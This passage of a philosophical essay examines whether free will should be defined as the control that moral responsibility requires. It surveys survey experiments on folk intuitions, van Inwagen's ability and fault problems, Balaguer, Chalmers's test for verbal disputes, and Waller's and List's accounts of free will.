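Rose and Nichols (2013) argued that the influence runs the other way. People first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible, they proposed, and this leads them to say that decisions have no effect. They compared the two hypotheses on new data using structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing proposed patterns of influence among several variables, and theirs fitted better. Murray and Nahmias (2014) ran an experiment that changed the supposed cause, rewriting the stories to make clear that determinism does not bypass the mind. For the abstract stories, agreement with the bypassing statements fell, and people ascribed more free will and responsibility. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of statistical models, and it favours Nahmias's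 view.

It doesn't show that everyone who gave the incompatibilist answer was confused, because the statements about bypassing are ambiguous. "Decisions have no effect" may mean that decisions cause nothing, which would be a misunderstanding. But Björnsson and Pereboom observe that it may also mean that decisions make no *ultimate* difference, because earlier events already settled what they would be. An incompatibilist can say that without being confused. Björnsson and Pereboom therefore gave 69 people a plainer statement, that earlier events cause an action by affecting what the agent believes and wants. Only ten disagreed or strongly disagreed, and participants' answers had almost no correlation with how much free will they ascribed (0.12). The sample was small, and Björnsson and Pereboom called for more studies. *Freedom From What* (Simmons, Rehren and colleagues, 2022) similarly found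 that participants who thought determinism excluded freedom generally accepted that desires and decisions cause actions.

### Participants who change the story

People who call Jeremy free may be making the opposite mistake, by imagining that he could still have done something the computer hadn't predicted. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, call this intrusion, because people bring their belief that human choices are undetermined into a story that rules it out. They gave versions of the supercomputer story and the repeating universe to 1,296 Americans. One question asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, that Jeremy would do something other than the computer predicted, and only 0 fits the story.

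Inarimori and colleagues report that 79 percent of people who read a concrete story about a character named Jeremy gave a compatibilist answer about free will, but only 27 percent both gave that answer and put the chance of Jeremy acting otherwise at zero. About two thirds of the apparent compatibilists therefore thought he might act otherwise. Their answers can't show that ordinary people consider free will compatible with determinism, because they were not thinking about determinism.

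Intrusion, in which people read indeterminism into a deterministic story, doesn't explain why concrete stories attract more compatibilist answers than abstract ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that 47 percent of participants accepted that the agent in a concrete story could not act otherwise, compared with 32 percent for an abstract one, so intrusion was more common with abstract stories.

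A 2023 study by Nadelhoffer and two colleagues suggests that few people can follow a deterministic story consistently. Nearly all of the 377 participants passed a simple check on whether earlier events cause everything in Universe A. Yet 67 percent of those tested for intrusion agreed with at least one statement that contradicted the story, as did 98 percent of those tested for bypassing. The 98 percent figure may be too high if the statements allowed the harmless reading that Björnsson and Pereboom describe.

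Time loops may be easier to imagine. *One more time* describes five studies about people who relive the same events repeatedly. Most participants said without prompting that everyone would act the same way each time. In two of the studies, those who expected the same behaviour in 100 loops out of 100 still ascribed free will and responsibility. This is some evidence that intrusion doesn't account for all compatibilist answers. But a person can expect Jeremy to rob the bank every time without believing that the past forces him to, just as we might expect an honest cashier to leave the till alone each time the evening repeated.

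### One score for two questions

Even if these disputes about determinism were settled, we could not use most of the experiments to determine whether the responsibility definition fits ordinary usage. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have most commonly studied the concept of free will by asking whether people in deterministic stories are responsible. Nichols and Knobe asked only about responsibility, though philosophers often cite their results in arguments about free will.

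Nahmias and Murray asked about free will, but they averaged the answer with those about responsibility and blame. Suppose a participant strongly agreed that Jill was responsible and deserved blame, but strongly disagreed that Jill could have free will. The participant would score 6, 6 and 1, an average of 4.3. Since Nahmias and Murray counted only averages below 3.5 as incompatibilist, they would count this participant as a compatibilist. Yet these are the kind of answers that would show that defining free will as the control that moral accountability requires doesn't fit what ordinary people mean.

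Averaging makes sense for a researcher who already believes that free will is whatever responsibility requires. But the results then can't support that belief, because the researcher relied on it to justify averaging.

Caruso and Morris cite a different kind of evidence, experiments that link belief in free will to support for retribution. Such a link could exist whatever people mean by "free will". Their argument also needs the belief to cause the support, but the causation may run the other way, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes evidence that the desire to punish produces belief in free will. The link is also sometimes weak. *People Are Not Sure What Free Will is* reports that participants ascribed less free will to people who acted immorally than to people who did something neutral, but were slightly more inclined to punish those who acted immorally.

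### Asking about free will and responsibility separately

Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility*, examined the link between free will and moral responsibility. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, read that neuroscientists will soon find out exactly how brain processes cause our decisions, but will never be able to predict those decisions any better than now. In one group, 60 percent said that if the neuroscientists are right, we can still make decisions of our own free will. In another group, 84 percent said that we should be held morally responsible.

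In the next experiment, the same people answered both questions, and the order affected their answers about free will. When the free will question came first, 29 of 52 people affirmed free will and 40 affirmed responsibility. When the responsibility question came first, 41 of 56 affirmed free will and 42 affirmed responsibility.

Figdor and Phelan noticed that "should be held responsible" might only mean that it is a good idea to treat people as responsible, even if they aren't. When they asked whether we *are* responsible, the gap between free will and responsibility shrank to 61 versus 65 percent, which was not statistically significant. When they then changed the decision in the story from eating a banana to cheating friends at poker, 63 percent affirmed free will and 73 percent responsibility, a significant difference.

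They concluded that ordinary people do not think responsibility requires free will. In the poker results, however, only about one in nine participants contradicted the definition's prediction. The reported totals and significance levels fit only one division of the 101 participants: 11 affirmed responsibility and denied free will, one did the reverse, and 89 gave the same answer to both questions.

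Figdor and Phelan also propose that free will may require responsibility, because "he did it of his own free will" implies "he did it", which makes him the cause and so the responsible party. But this is only causal responsibility, the kind a hurricane has for a flood, and accountability requires more.

Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility Without Freedom*, found that the same change in a story can shift judgements of freedom and responsibility in opposite directions. They recruited 133 people through university mailing lists and gave them eight short stories about Matthias, who picks up a pen or signs a job contract. The stories varied whether his options were identical or very different, and whether he deliberated carefully or acted spontaneously. One group rated how free each action was from 0 to 100, and another rated how responsible Matthias was for it. Averaged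 over the stories, ratings of freedom rose from 64 when he deliberated to 72 when he acted spontaneously, while ratings of responsibility fell from 88 to 72.

Vierkant and colleagues see a resemblance to semicompatibilism, though they did not test whether people accept it. Their results pose a difficulty for the view that people use "free" for the control that responsibility requires, since deliberating seems to give Matthias more of that control. But the definition requires only that a responsible person have *enough* control, and the average rating of freedom was above 50 in every story. There is also little reason to blame Matthias for taking a pen, so participants may have meant little more by "responsible" than "he did it on purpose".

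Simmons and colleagues found that almost none of their participants distinguished free action from free will, which makes it hard to object that the earlier studies asked about freedom and not about free will. Their two online studies used a story in which the past determines an act and a story like Frankfurt's, in which someone stands ready to intervene if the agent wavers. They found evidence that people who called the act free were thinking of freedom from constraint, and that people who denied it was free were thinking of freedom from determination in the first story and from inevitability in the second.

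One of the main findings Simmons and colleagues list is that many participants ascribed responsibility without freedom. This is a more serious problem for the definition than the 11 people in the poker study. These participants were not confused, because a person can sensibly hold that the past determined what Mara did, that she was not free in that sense, and that she is still to blame. They use "free" for something they think responsibility doesn't require.

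### Asking people what free will is

Psychologists have also directly studied what people mean by free will. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, a systematic review of this research, finds that the ordinary notion centres on choosing in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of constraints. This notion is close to what van Inwagen finds in the everyday phrase "of her own free will", and it does not involve blame.

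Leaving moral responsibility out of a description of free will doesn't settle whether people connect the two. Someone asked to describe a key may mention a notched piece of metal without mentioning locks, even though a key is something that works a lock. There is also evidence that people do make the connection. *Belief in Free Will*, an overview from the existential psychology society ISSEP, cites a 2011 study in which people's autobiographical accounts of free will emphasized moral behaviour and personal responsibility.

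People's answers about what free will is compatible with again depend on the story. In *What does “free will” mean* (2025), 197 Americans considered people whose preferences, genes, brain function or exposure to advertising had shaped their actions. The study responded to the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who argues that free will would require complete independence from influences we don't control. In all four cases most participants said that the person had free will, and a majority denied it only when the person had taken a drug that enforced compliance. Carstensen, in a thesis at Munich, found that people think free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. The two findings are consistent, since advertising can influence a purchase without determining it.

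The ability definition doesn't clearly match ordinary usage either. In *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will*, Gavenas, Hieronymi and Maoz (2022) found that people rated free will and control highly for both arbitrary and deliberate decisions, but their ratings of the ability to decide otherwise followed a different pattern. Participants in *People Are Not Sure What Free Will Is* described free will in their own words, and their descriptions were unclear.

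The evidence gives the responsibility definition modest support. Most people give matching answers to questions about free will and responsibility, at least in some settings, but a sizeable minority do not. When people explain what "free will" means, they talk mainly about choice and the absence of constraint.

### How much usage should count

Nahmias and his colleagues thought that a theory of freedom that conflicts with ordinary judgements should explain why those judgements are mistaken. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions a reason to doubt that ordinary judgements matter so much. Even people with scientific training have mistaken beliefs about how objects move, so perhaps people's beliefs about free will should not constrain theories either. This is a fair reason not to use surveys to decide whether Mara could have free will in a deterministic world. But it is no reason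 to ignore surveys about what a word means, since people can be wrong about how a ball moves but not, collectively, about what they use the word "ball" for.

How much the evidence matters depends on what a defender of the definition claims. If she claims that it captures the ordinary meaning of "free will", the participants who ascribe responsibility without freedom count against her. If, like Vargas, she treats "free will" as a term of art, they don't count against her, but then she can't cite fit with ordinary usage as an advantage of the definition.

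The technical meaning of a word often differs from its ordinary meaning without causing trouble. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, but physicists don't conclude from this that porters should go unpaid. Free will skeptics, however, address the public and draw conclusions about prisons and blame. When they say that nobody has free will, many listeners will take them to mean that people never choose what they want without being forced, which most skeptics don't believe. A skeptic who wants to change how courts treat thieves would do better to tell the public that nobody deserves to suffer.

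## 2008 to 2025: the objection that one term covers several questions

A technical term does no harm as long as the specialists who use it mean the same thing by it. Van Inwagen argues that "free will" no longer meets this condition. In a 2015 lecture, published in Jansen and Näger's *Peter van Inwagen* (2018), he recalled that almost all analytic philosophers writing in English used the ability definition from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. They could share the term as lawyers share "tort". Philosophers then corrected the definition until, as van Inwagen put it in 2025, they had "improved" it "into uselessness".

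The corrections went in different directions. Galen Strawson made free will the capacity for ultimate responsibility. Kane kept the ability to act otherwise but added that a free agent must be responsible, to some degree, for anything that was a sufficient reason, cause or motive for her act. He thought it fortunate that the concept of free will contained more than the ability to act otherwise, because debates about whether people could have that ability in a deterministic world seem never to end. Others adopted the responsibility definition.

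Van Inwagen, who doubts that there is any such concept, compares "free will" to "realism". One philosopher uses "realism" for the doctrine that universals exist, another for the doctrine that truth does not depend on minds or cultures, and a third for the doctrine that a material world exists outside our perceptions. If each told the others that they had misunderstood what realism *is*, nobody could win the argument. He thinks arguments about what free will is make no more sense.

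In a 2008 paper, *How to Think about the Problem of Free Will*, Peter van Inwagen warned readers never to define free will as whatever freedom moral responsibility requires. He also asked them to find a new name, such as "MR-compatibilism", for the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Bailey's *Papers by Peter van Inwagen* lists a 2017 essay whose title prints "free will" with asterisks, as if it were a swear word.

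Van Inwagen's comparison with "realism" doesn't fully support his objection to the responsibility definition. If nobody can be wrong about what free will is, then a philosopher who stipulates that definition isn't wrong either. Van Inwagen has to show that her stipulation is a bad one, and he gives two reasons. He argues that the ability definition relies on the everyday word "able", which is clearer than "whatever control responsibility requires", and that the newer definitions have obscured the problem philosophers were trying to solve.

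Van Inwagen admits that "able" is ambiguous too, since people keep general abilities that they can't use at the moment. He picks out the sense he wants by asking what a person could promise. A concert pianist stranded on an island without a piano can't sincerely promise to play this evening, because he doesn't believe that he is able to in this sense. This fixes the meaning fairly well without assuming anything about determinism, so the charge of obscurity seems to apply more to van Inwagen's opponents.

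### The problem without the phrase

Van Inwagen thinks that a philosopher ought to be able to state a thesis without relying on any particular word. He says he could rewrite his 1983 book, *An Essay on Free Will*, so that it kept every argument and never used the word "free". In 2025 he replaced the old problem of free will and determinism with two others:

- **The ability problem.** Someone is trying to decide between two courses of action that exclude each other. If determinism is true, can it be that she is able to take the one and also able to take the other?
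- **The fault problem.** Suppose that everyone who deliberates in this way is unable to take at least one of the two courses. Has anything ever been anyone's fault?

The ability problem is whether Mara, standing at the till, was able to leave the money as well as take it. The consequence argument is meant to show that in a deterministic world she was not able to leave it. The fault problem is whether, in that case, it is still her fault that the owner is 200 euros short.

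Van Inwagen answers that nothing would be anyone's fault. He argues from a story about Henry, who promises to feed his cat and then accepts an invitation to spend the week with the President at Camp David. The cat starves. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something that Henry did not do and should have done. Suppose it is feeding the cat.
2. If Henry should have fed the cat, then "You should feed the cat" would have been the right answer if he had asked for advice while he was deciding.
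3. That answer is right only if Henry was able to feed the cat.
4. So if the cat's death is Henry's fault, he was able to act otherwise than he did.

Van Inwagen supports the third step with the example of a man who has a couple of hundred dollars and wants to know where to take Alison for dinner that night. It would be absurd to recommend a restaurant in Paris, and more absurd to admit knowing that he can't get there but stand by the advice.

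The thing Henry should have done may lie far in the past. Suppose an ambulance driver goes to the wrong address, and a patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he couldn't have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes, so he was almost certainly unable to drive to the right one. The death is still his fault, because he took the drug voluntarily, knowing what it did to him. It therefore follows only that a person at fault was able *at some point* to act otherwise.

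Van Inwagen considers the kind of neurosurgeon that Frankfurt's followers would add to the case. Nellie wants Henry to go to Camp David and will reverse his decision if he decides to stay at home. He decides to go, so she does nothing. Van Inwagen argues that an adviser who knew all about Nellie would be giving Henry bad advice by telling him to "stay at home and feed the cat", since Henry can't follow it. He infers that it is not true that Henry should have stayed at home. He concludes that the argument survives, and that it never relied on the principle Frankfurt attacked.

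He is right that the argument doesn't mention that principle, but anyone who thought Jones responsible for his vote will find the result hard to accept. Henry leaves the cat to starve so that he can spend a week with the President, whether or not Nellie is waiting. If her presence means that he should not have stayed at home, then the cat's death is his fault only if he should have done something else. He could still have *decided* to stay, since Nellie acts only after that. But the decision would not have saved the cat, and it seems strange for his fault to depend on it. A critic can reject the first step and say that the death is Henry's fault because of what he did and why. Advice is for someone who still has to choose, so it must take account of every obstacle, including one that doesn't affect what he goes on to do.

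The two problems are useful even to someone who rejects this argument. In the Münster lecture van Inwagen set out a paradox that they lead to, and said that he had given up trying to solve it. At least one of these must be true:

- The arguments that determinism would leave nobody able to act otherwise are mistaken.
- The arguments that *in*determinism would leave nobody able to act otherwise, because undetermined acts would be matters of chance, are mistaken.
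- The arguments that fault requires the ability to act otherwise are mistaken.
- Nothing is ever anyone's fault.

Fischer rejects the arguments about fault, and the American philosopher David Lewis rejected those about determinism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lewis distinguished breaking a law of nature from being able to do something that would have required a law to be broken. If Mara had left the money in a deterministic world, some small event just before would have had to violate the actual laws. She would not have caused that event, so being able to leave the money does not require being able to break a law.

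On the responsibility definition, Lewis and Fischer both count as holding that free will is compatible with determinism, since both think Mara could be accountable in a deterministic world. But Lewis thinks she could leave the money, and Fischer thinks it doesn't matter whether she could. The newer definition gives one name to two answers that differ on where the mistake lies, which is the best evidence for van Inwagen's charge that it hides the problem.

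### Which question is about human beings

The American philosopher Mark Balaguer, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate* (2009), divides the subject in another way. He separates three questions:

1. Which kinds of freedom do people have?
2. What is free will?
3. Which kinds of freedom does moral responsibility require?

He uses "kinds of freedom" to mean the powers that philosophers have proposed as free will. Humean freedom is the ability to act and choose in line with one's desires. Frankfurtian freedom is the ability to control which of one's desires one acts on. A person has libertarian freedom if some of her decisions are undetermined and are under her control partly because they are undetermined.

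Balaguer argues that only the question of which kinds of freedom people have concerns the nature of human decisions. He imagines that astronomers have discovered an object, Wilma, orbiting the sun beyond Pluto. They know its size, composition and path. Two linguists disagree about whether the word "planet", as people use it, applies to Wilma. The answer determines whether "There is a tenth planet" is true, but the astronomers would learn nothing new about the solar system from it. Similarly, if we knew that Mara had Humean freedom and lacked libertarian freedom, finding out which of them "free will" refers to would teach us nothing more about how she came to take the money.

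Balaguer allows that a definition of free will might have to pick out the freedom that responsibility requires, not just record ordinary usage. He thinks his objection would still hold, because it applies equally to "moral responsibility". Suppose Hume-responsibility requires only Humean freedom, and libertarian-responsibility requires libertarian freedom. We would then already know that Mara is Hume-responsible for the theft and not libertarian-responsible. In his view, asking whether she is *morally* responsible is then only asking which of these the words mean.

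A person could therefore consistently believe both that human beings have libertarian freedom and that compatibilism is true, since "free will" might turn out to mean Humean freedom. None of the traditional labels describes this combination.

McKenna objected that if we learned what kind of freedom is necessary for responsibility, and established that some people are responsible, we would learn something substantive about how people deliberate. Balaguer (2012), in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, answered that the question about responsibility is still semantic. McKenna's inference is valid, and van Inwagen argues similarly, taking it as evident that some things are people's fault. But the inference needs the premise that Mara is responsible in the sense that requires that freedom. If that sense requires libertarian freedom, her owner's confidence that she is to blame is poor evidence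 about whether anything determined her decision.

Balaguer is less convincing about fairness. He considers the suggestion that we ask which kind of responsibility makes it fair to hold someone responsible. He replies that each kind presumably has its own kind of fairness, and that asking which is *really* fair could only be a question about the ordinary word "fair". But two judges could agree that Mara has Humean freedom and nothing more, and agree about how English speakers use "fair", yet disagree about whether to lock her up. Their disagreement wouldn't be about a word. It wouldn't be about how she made her decision either, so Balaguer's main claim stands.

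He recommends that we list the kinds of freedom and ask of each one whether people have it, whether it could exist in a deterministic world, whether responsibility requires it and whether it is worth wanting. In his contribution to *A dialogue on Free Will*, he even accepts that responsibility requires free will, because the ordinary notions of both are vague in parallel ways. Some cases lead us to think that responsibility requires libertarian freedom and others that it doesn't, and he doubts that there is a single correct answer.

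### Stipulation, and a change of shoes

Defenders of the responsibility definition could answer that they are not analysing an ordinary notion. Kane described it as useful to define free will simply as whatever kind of freedom responsibility requires. Rossi and Warfield deny that this is useful. The definition can't settle whether responsibility requires freedom, though it appears to. Responsibility may turn out to require no kind of freedom, as in Smith's theory, and the definition would then refer to nothing.

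Rossi and Warfield also explain why it is an open question whether responsibility requires freedom. Suppose Michael has broken a glass. If somebody forced him to, or if he dropped it by accident, he is not responsible. They point out that the force itself may be what clears him, although it is natural to infer that he is not responsible *because* he didn't break the glass freely. Other ways of being unfree might not clear him. Perhaps an intervener like Frankfurt's Black stood ready to make him break the glass, or his settled character made it inevitable that he would. Someone who thinks that freedom requires alternatives may judge that Michael was not free in either case and still hold him responsible.

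The danger seems small if we are discussing accountability and say "control" instead of "freedom". Hardly anyone thinks it fair to resent a man for breaking a glass when someone else swung his arm. But the definition is safe here only because it commits its users to so little. If accountability required only that people move their own arms, they would still have free will under this definition, but few philosophers would think that this had been worth arguing about since antiquity.

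Rossi and Warfield also argue that being free with respect to an act doesn't imply being responsible for it. In their example, Lauren freely changes into more comfortable shoes at the office, and nothing of moral consequence depends on it. It would be odd to call her responsible for this in the sense that matters to blame. They mention, but don't pursue, the option of claiming only that freedom implies responsibility for morally significant acts.

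Lauren's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that free will exists only where praise and blame apply. Balaguer thinks such cases matter because control over the countless small decisions, such as whether to have eggs or cereal, is as important as control over the few large ones. Someone who couldn't control the small ones, he argues, would not have control over her life.

The responsibility definition can accommodate this. It identifies a power by its part in responsibility, but people may use that power where responsibility is not at issue. Similarly, the substance in lemons that prevents scurvy is still there when a healthy person eats one. Lauren has free will about changing her shoes if she has the control she would need to be accountable for it, supposing that it mattered. If a colleague with a broken ankle had urgently needed those shoes, others might have blamed Lauren for keeping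 them, but her control over changing them would have been the same. Pereboom's 2014 definition of responsibility contains a similar supposition about what the person understands.

The reply works for Lauren, but it is harder to defend for Shoemaker's psychopath. On Wallace's theory, accountability requires the power to grasp moral reasons and act on them, which the psychopath lacks. If that power is part of the control that accountability requires, the psychopath has no free will in choosing his shoes, although he chooses them just as Lauren chooses hers. A defender could say that grasping moral reasons is a requirement separate from control. She would then have to explain why the remaining control, which the psychopath shares with everyone else, is what philosophers have been arguing about.

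### Chalmers's test

Whether the dispute over free will is merely verbal depends on who is disputing. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His opening example is William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but is never behind it. People who agree on these facts and still argue about whether he goes round the squirrel disagree only about what "go round" means.

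People can't always say what they mean by a word, so Chalmers suggests that the parties to a dispute stop using it. They then look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to agree about the original sentence too. If they find no such sentence, the original dispute was probably verbal. Free will is the first philosophical example he works through, and he stresses that the outcome depends on which two people are disagreeing.

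Suppose Fischer says "Free will is compatible with determinism", using the responsibility definition, and van Inwagen denies it, using the ability definition. Their dispute about this sentence is verbal. If Fischer persuaded van Inwagen that fault doesn't require the ability to act otherwise, van Inwagen would still say that determinism rules out free will, because his definition doesn't mention fault. The verbal dispute conceals a substantive one, which they can state without using "free will", about whether Mara could be at fault in a deterministic world if she was unable to leave the money.

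Chalmers places this pair among those who differ mainly over what an agent could have done. That description fits van Inwagen's dispute with Lewis better, because Fischer, as a semicompatibilist, does not need to rebut the consequence argument.

Pereboom says that people lack free will, and Dennett says that they have it. Chalmers does not discuss this pair, but he judges that Smart and Pereboom agree about responsibility and differ over the term "free will", and Dennett's view of punishment has much in common with Smart's. If we set the term aside, Pereboom and Dennett agree that people control themselves and respond to reasons, that determinism would not prevent this, and that nobody deserves to suffer regardless of whether the suffering does any good. They may still disagree about fixed sentences for crimes, or about how much resentment a decent society needs, but settling those matters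 would give neither a reason to change his mind about whether people have free will.

Dennett's defence of the phrase supports this diagnosis. In a 2013 book, which van Inwagen discussed in his lecture, Dennett agreed with scientists that free will is an illusion if it means a magical isolation from causes. But he compared free will to colour and called it "as real as colors". Science has shown that colour is unlike what people supposed, he argued, yet nobody concludes that paint shops are frauds. Van Inwagen calls this kind of writing verbal essentialism, meaning that nothing would be left of it without the technical term. That is too harsh, since Dennett's claims about self-control would remain, although Pereboom accepts those claims.

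The labels that the four philosophers receive depend heavily on the definition:

| Philosopher | View stated without "free will" | Ability definition | Responsibility definition | Control that basic desert requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen | If determinism is true, nobody is able to act otherwise and nothing is anyone's fault. Some things are people's fault | Libertarian | Libertarian | Unclear, since he argues about fault and not about desert |
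| Fischer | People could be responsible in a deterministic world even if they were unable to act otherwise | Incompatibilist or undecided | Compatibilist | Compatibilist |
| Dennett | Ordinary self-control is enough for the penalties of a practice that does good | Compatibilist | Compatibilist | Skeptic |
| Pereboom | Nobody deserves to suffer just for having done wrong, but protest and protection are legitimate | Unsettled, since his skepticism concerns the sources of acts | Skeptic, if accountability includes resentment | Skeptic |

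Dennett and Fischer both change labels without changing their minds about anything except a word.

### The dispute that survives

Defenders of the responsibility definition can accept most of this and reply that the dispute they care about passes the test. Pereboom and Fischer disagree about whether Mara, in a deterministic world, could deserve blame just for having knowingly taken the money. That sentence uses neither "free will" nor "moral responsibility", and both philosophers understand it. Chalmers himself treats the disagreement between P. F. Strawson and his son Galen as a substantive one about responsibility.

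Balaguer would presumably divide "deserve" as he divided "responsible", into one kind of desert that requires libertarian freedom and another that doesn't. If the parties then stop using "deserve" too, they will still disagree about whether there is any reason to hurt Mara that does not depend on the good it would do. They may eventually have no other words for restating their disagreement, but Chalmers warns that this doesn't make a dispute verbal. If a language had only one moral term, "good", its speakers could not restate their moral disagreements without it, but those disagreements would be just as real. He thinks some philosophers' disputes about free will rest on a basic concept of this kind, moral responsibility, while others rest on the concept of what an agent could have done.

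So the reply shows that a real dispute lies behind the responsibility definition, but not that this dispute has a better claim to the name "free will" than the one between van Inwagen and Lewis, which also survives the test. Chalmers thinks that most philosophical terms have several roles, which different things may fill, and that little depends on which of them gets the word. He allows for exceptions where one role matters far more than the others. A defender would have to argue that free will is such an exception. The survival of the dispute over deserved blame doesn't support that argument, because she and her opponents have just stated the dispute without mentioning free will.

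## 2011 to 2026: accounts of free will that leave responsibility out

Some philosophers explain what free will is without mentioning blame. Van Inwagen has long done so with the ability definition. More recently, Bruce Waller and Christian List have treated free will as a natural capacity that some animals have too. Waller also holds that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything, while List leaves responsibility as a separate question. Pereboom and Fischer, who do argue about blame, can state their dispute without the words "free will".

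### Waller: free will without responsibility

Waller attacked moral responsibility in a 2011 book, and in *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility* (2015) he tried to explain why people cling to it. In Ryan Lake's symposium on the later book, Waller explained why he nevertheless believes in free will.

Waller thinks free will evolved as the capacity to balance returning to what has worked against exploring alternatives. A mouse that finds seeds under the same log every night does best to keep returning there, but it should also try other places now and then, because the seeds may run out or an owl may start to hunt nearby. The less reliable the log becomes, the more the mouse should explore. Free will in this sense consists of open alternatives and control over one's choices among them in line with one's needs and preferences. Waller finds it in white-footed mice and chimpanzees, and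 a commuter uses it when roadworks block the usual way to work. It does not require alternatives that are independent of the chooser's character and circumstances, which he says are for gods.

Philosophers usually hesitate to say that mice have free will because mice are not to blame for anything. The 2010 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, for example, criticizes definitions like Hume's because some animals that nobody holds responsible would satisfy them. Waller agrees that it is absurd to blame a mouse, but only because he thinks it absurd to blame any animal, humans included. If nobody is responsible, the fact that mice are blameless is no reason to deny them free will.

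Waller also thinks the link with responsibility has spoiled both traditional theories. Libertarians wanted to show that people deserve punishment, so they turned an ordinary preference for having options into a godlike power to create oneself. Compatibilists rejected that power and came to distrust alternatives altogether. Waller says they ended up with theories on which a slave gains free will when his masters have beaten him into embracing his slavery. This is unfair to Frankfurt, one of his targets, who held that an addict who is glad to be addicted may be responsible but does not have free will.

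Caruso and Morris reply that Waller sidesteps the dispute. Almost nobody denies that people can compare alternatives and vary their behaviour, so on his definition compatibilists and incompatibilists would have nothing to argue about. They disagree about whether such abilities are enough for people to deserve blame. Caruso and Morris suggest calling the capacity "behavioral variability" instead, though they grant that it may bear on how we should treat animals.

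Waller answers that the capacity matters a great deal to people who lose it. Residents of a care home may have no say in when they get up, when they eat and with whom, or when they can be alone, and psychologists have documented how debilitating this is. Assembly-line workers can suffer a similar loss, and neither group's complaint has anything to do with blame.

Caruso and Morris are right that none of this tells us whether Mara deserves blame for taking the 200 euros. But Waller has answered that question elsewhere, and he agrees with Caruso that she does not. He sidesteps the dispute about free will only if that dispute is about deserved blame, which is itself in dispute. A better objection is that he also leaves van Inwagen's question unanswered. A mouse that varies its path from night to night uses several paths in a month, but it does not follow that the mouse was able to take a different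 path last Tuesday, given everything that had happened by then. Waller wants only the alternatives that help an animal cope with change, so he can set this question aside, but many philosophers have thought it was the question about free will.

Caruso and Waller also disagree about which vocabulary would do more to end retribution. Caruso and Morris describe an experiment in which Shariff and his colleagues gave some participants a passage by Francis Crick that rejects free will. Acting as jurors, these participants recommended about five years in prison for a killer whom treatment had already made safe, while those who read a neutral passage recommended about ten. Caruso fears that talk of free will sustains the desire to punish. Waller replies that people who believe strongly in free will nearly always believe in moral responsibility as well, so such studies cannot show which belief makes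 people more punitive. This difficulty applies to the experiment because Crick's passage also presents people as mechanisms, which may have weakened its readers' belief in both free will and moral responsibility.

Caruso compares the choice of whether to keep the term "free will" to choices scientists have made about other words. They kept "whale" after learning that whales are not fish, but gave up "phlogiston" when they found nothing that it named. Waller would gladly give up the term "free will" if doing so would end moral responsibility. By Chalmers's test, then, Caruso and Waller disagree about little except whether to keep the term and what they guess its effects to be.

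### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, restates an account that he developed in a 2019 book. He takes three conditions to be necessary for free will and, together, sufficient. Mara meets them as follows:

- **Intentional agency.** She pursues goals in the light of what she believes. She wants money and believes that there is some in the till.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There is more than one thing she could do. She could take the money or leave it.
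- **Causal control.** Her mental states make the difference to what she does. Without the intention to take the money she would not have taken it, and with that intention she would have taken it in other similar circumstances too.

The test for control explains why List attributes the theft to Mara's intention and not to the exact state of her brain. If a few of her neurons had fired differently, she might still have had the same intention and taken the money, so the precise pattern of neurons is too specific to be what made the difference. Someone who takes the money while sleepwalking fails the conditions, and List thinks someone who takes it under a compulsion does too.

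List argues that the second condition is compatible with determinism. Many different arrangements of atoms could underlie Mara's state of mind as she stands at the till. In a deterministic world, each arrangement leads to only one outcome, but some may lead to her taking the money and others to her leaving it. So if we hold fixed only her state of mind, both outcomes are possible. List thinks the state of mind is the right thing to hold fixed when we ask what an agent can do, because we explain what agents do by their states of mind and not by their atoms. Economists and historians, like everyone else, explain an action by assuming that the person had several options, weighed them in light of her goals and chose one. List concludes that if we cannot explain human behaviour well without that assumption, we have good evidence that it is true.

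List holds that free will requires alternatives even in the case of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. Dennett used the case to argue that a free choice needs no alternatives. List replies that Luther was able to recant but was not prepared to abandon his values.

Suppose a chimpanzee sees a banana while a stronger male is nearby, waits until he leaves and then takes it. She wants the banana and has some idea of what the male would do. She could grab it at once or wait. If she had not intended to get it, she would have wandered off. List thinks great apes plausibly meet all three conditions, in which case this chimpanzee has free will. A thermostat does not have free will, because although we could say that it "wants" the room to be warm and "chooses" to turn on the heating, a mechanical explanation is just as good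 and simpler.

The chimpanzee is still not accountable for taking the banana. List separates the question of whether she has free will, which is about how best to explain what she does, from the normative question of whether anyone may blame her. Responsibility requires both free will and moral cognition, which other animals largely lack. Defining free will as the control that accountability requires makes her harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether that control includes a grasp of moral reasons. The same problem arose for the psychopath choosing his shoes.

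### Does free will have to make blame fair?

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, objects that List does not address the traditional problem, which is whether people in a deterministic world could have the control that justifies holding them responsible. Social scientists assume that people choose among options, because the assumption helps to explain behaviour, but explaining a practice does not justify it. An anthropologist can explain an ancient people's sacrifices by their religious beliefs without showing that the sacrifices were justified. Similarly, a theory of choice might explain why the shop's owner blames Mara without showing that his blame is fair.

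List answered, in correspondence with Wright, that responsibility belongs to the same level of description as agency, so it depends on the options people have as agents, and physics is irrelevant. Wright accepts that we blame agents and not particles, but he points out that fair blame might require something that a science of behaviour can succeed without assuming.

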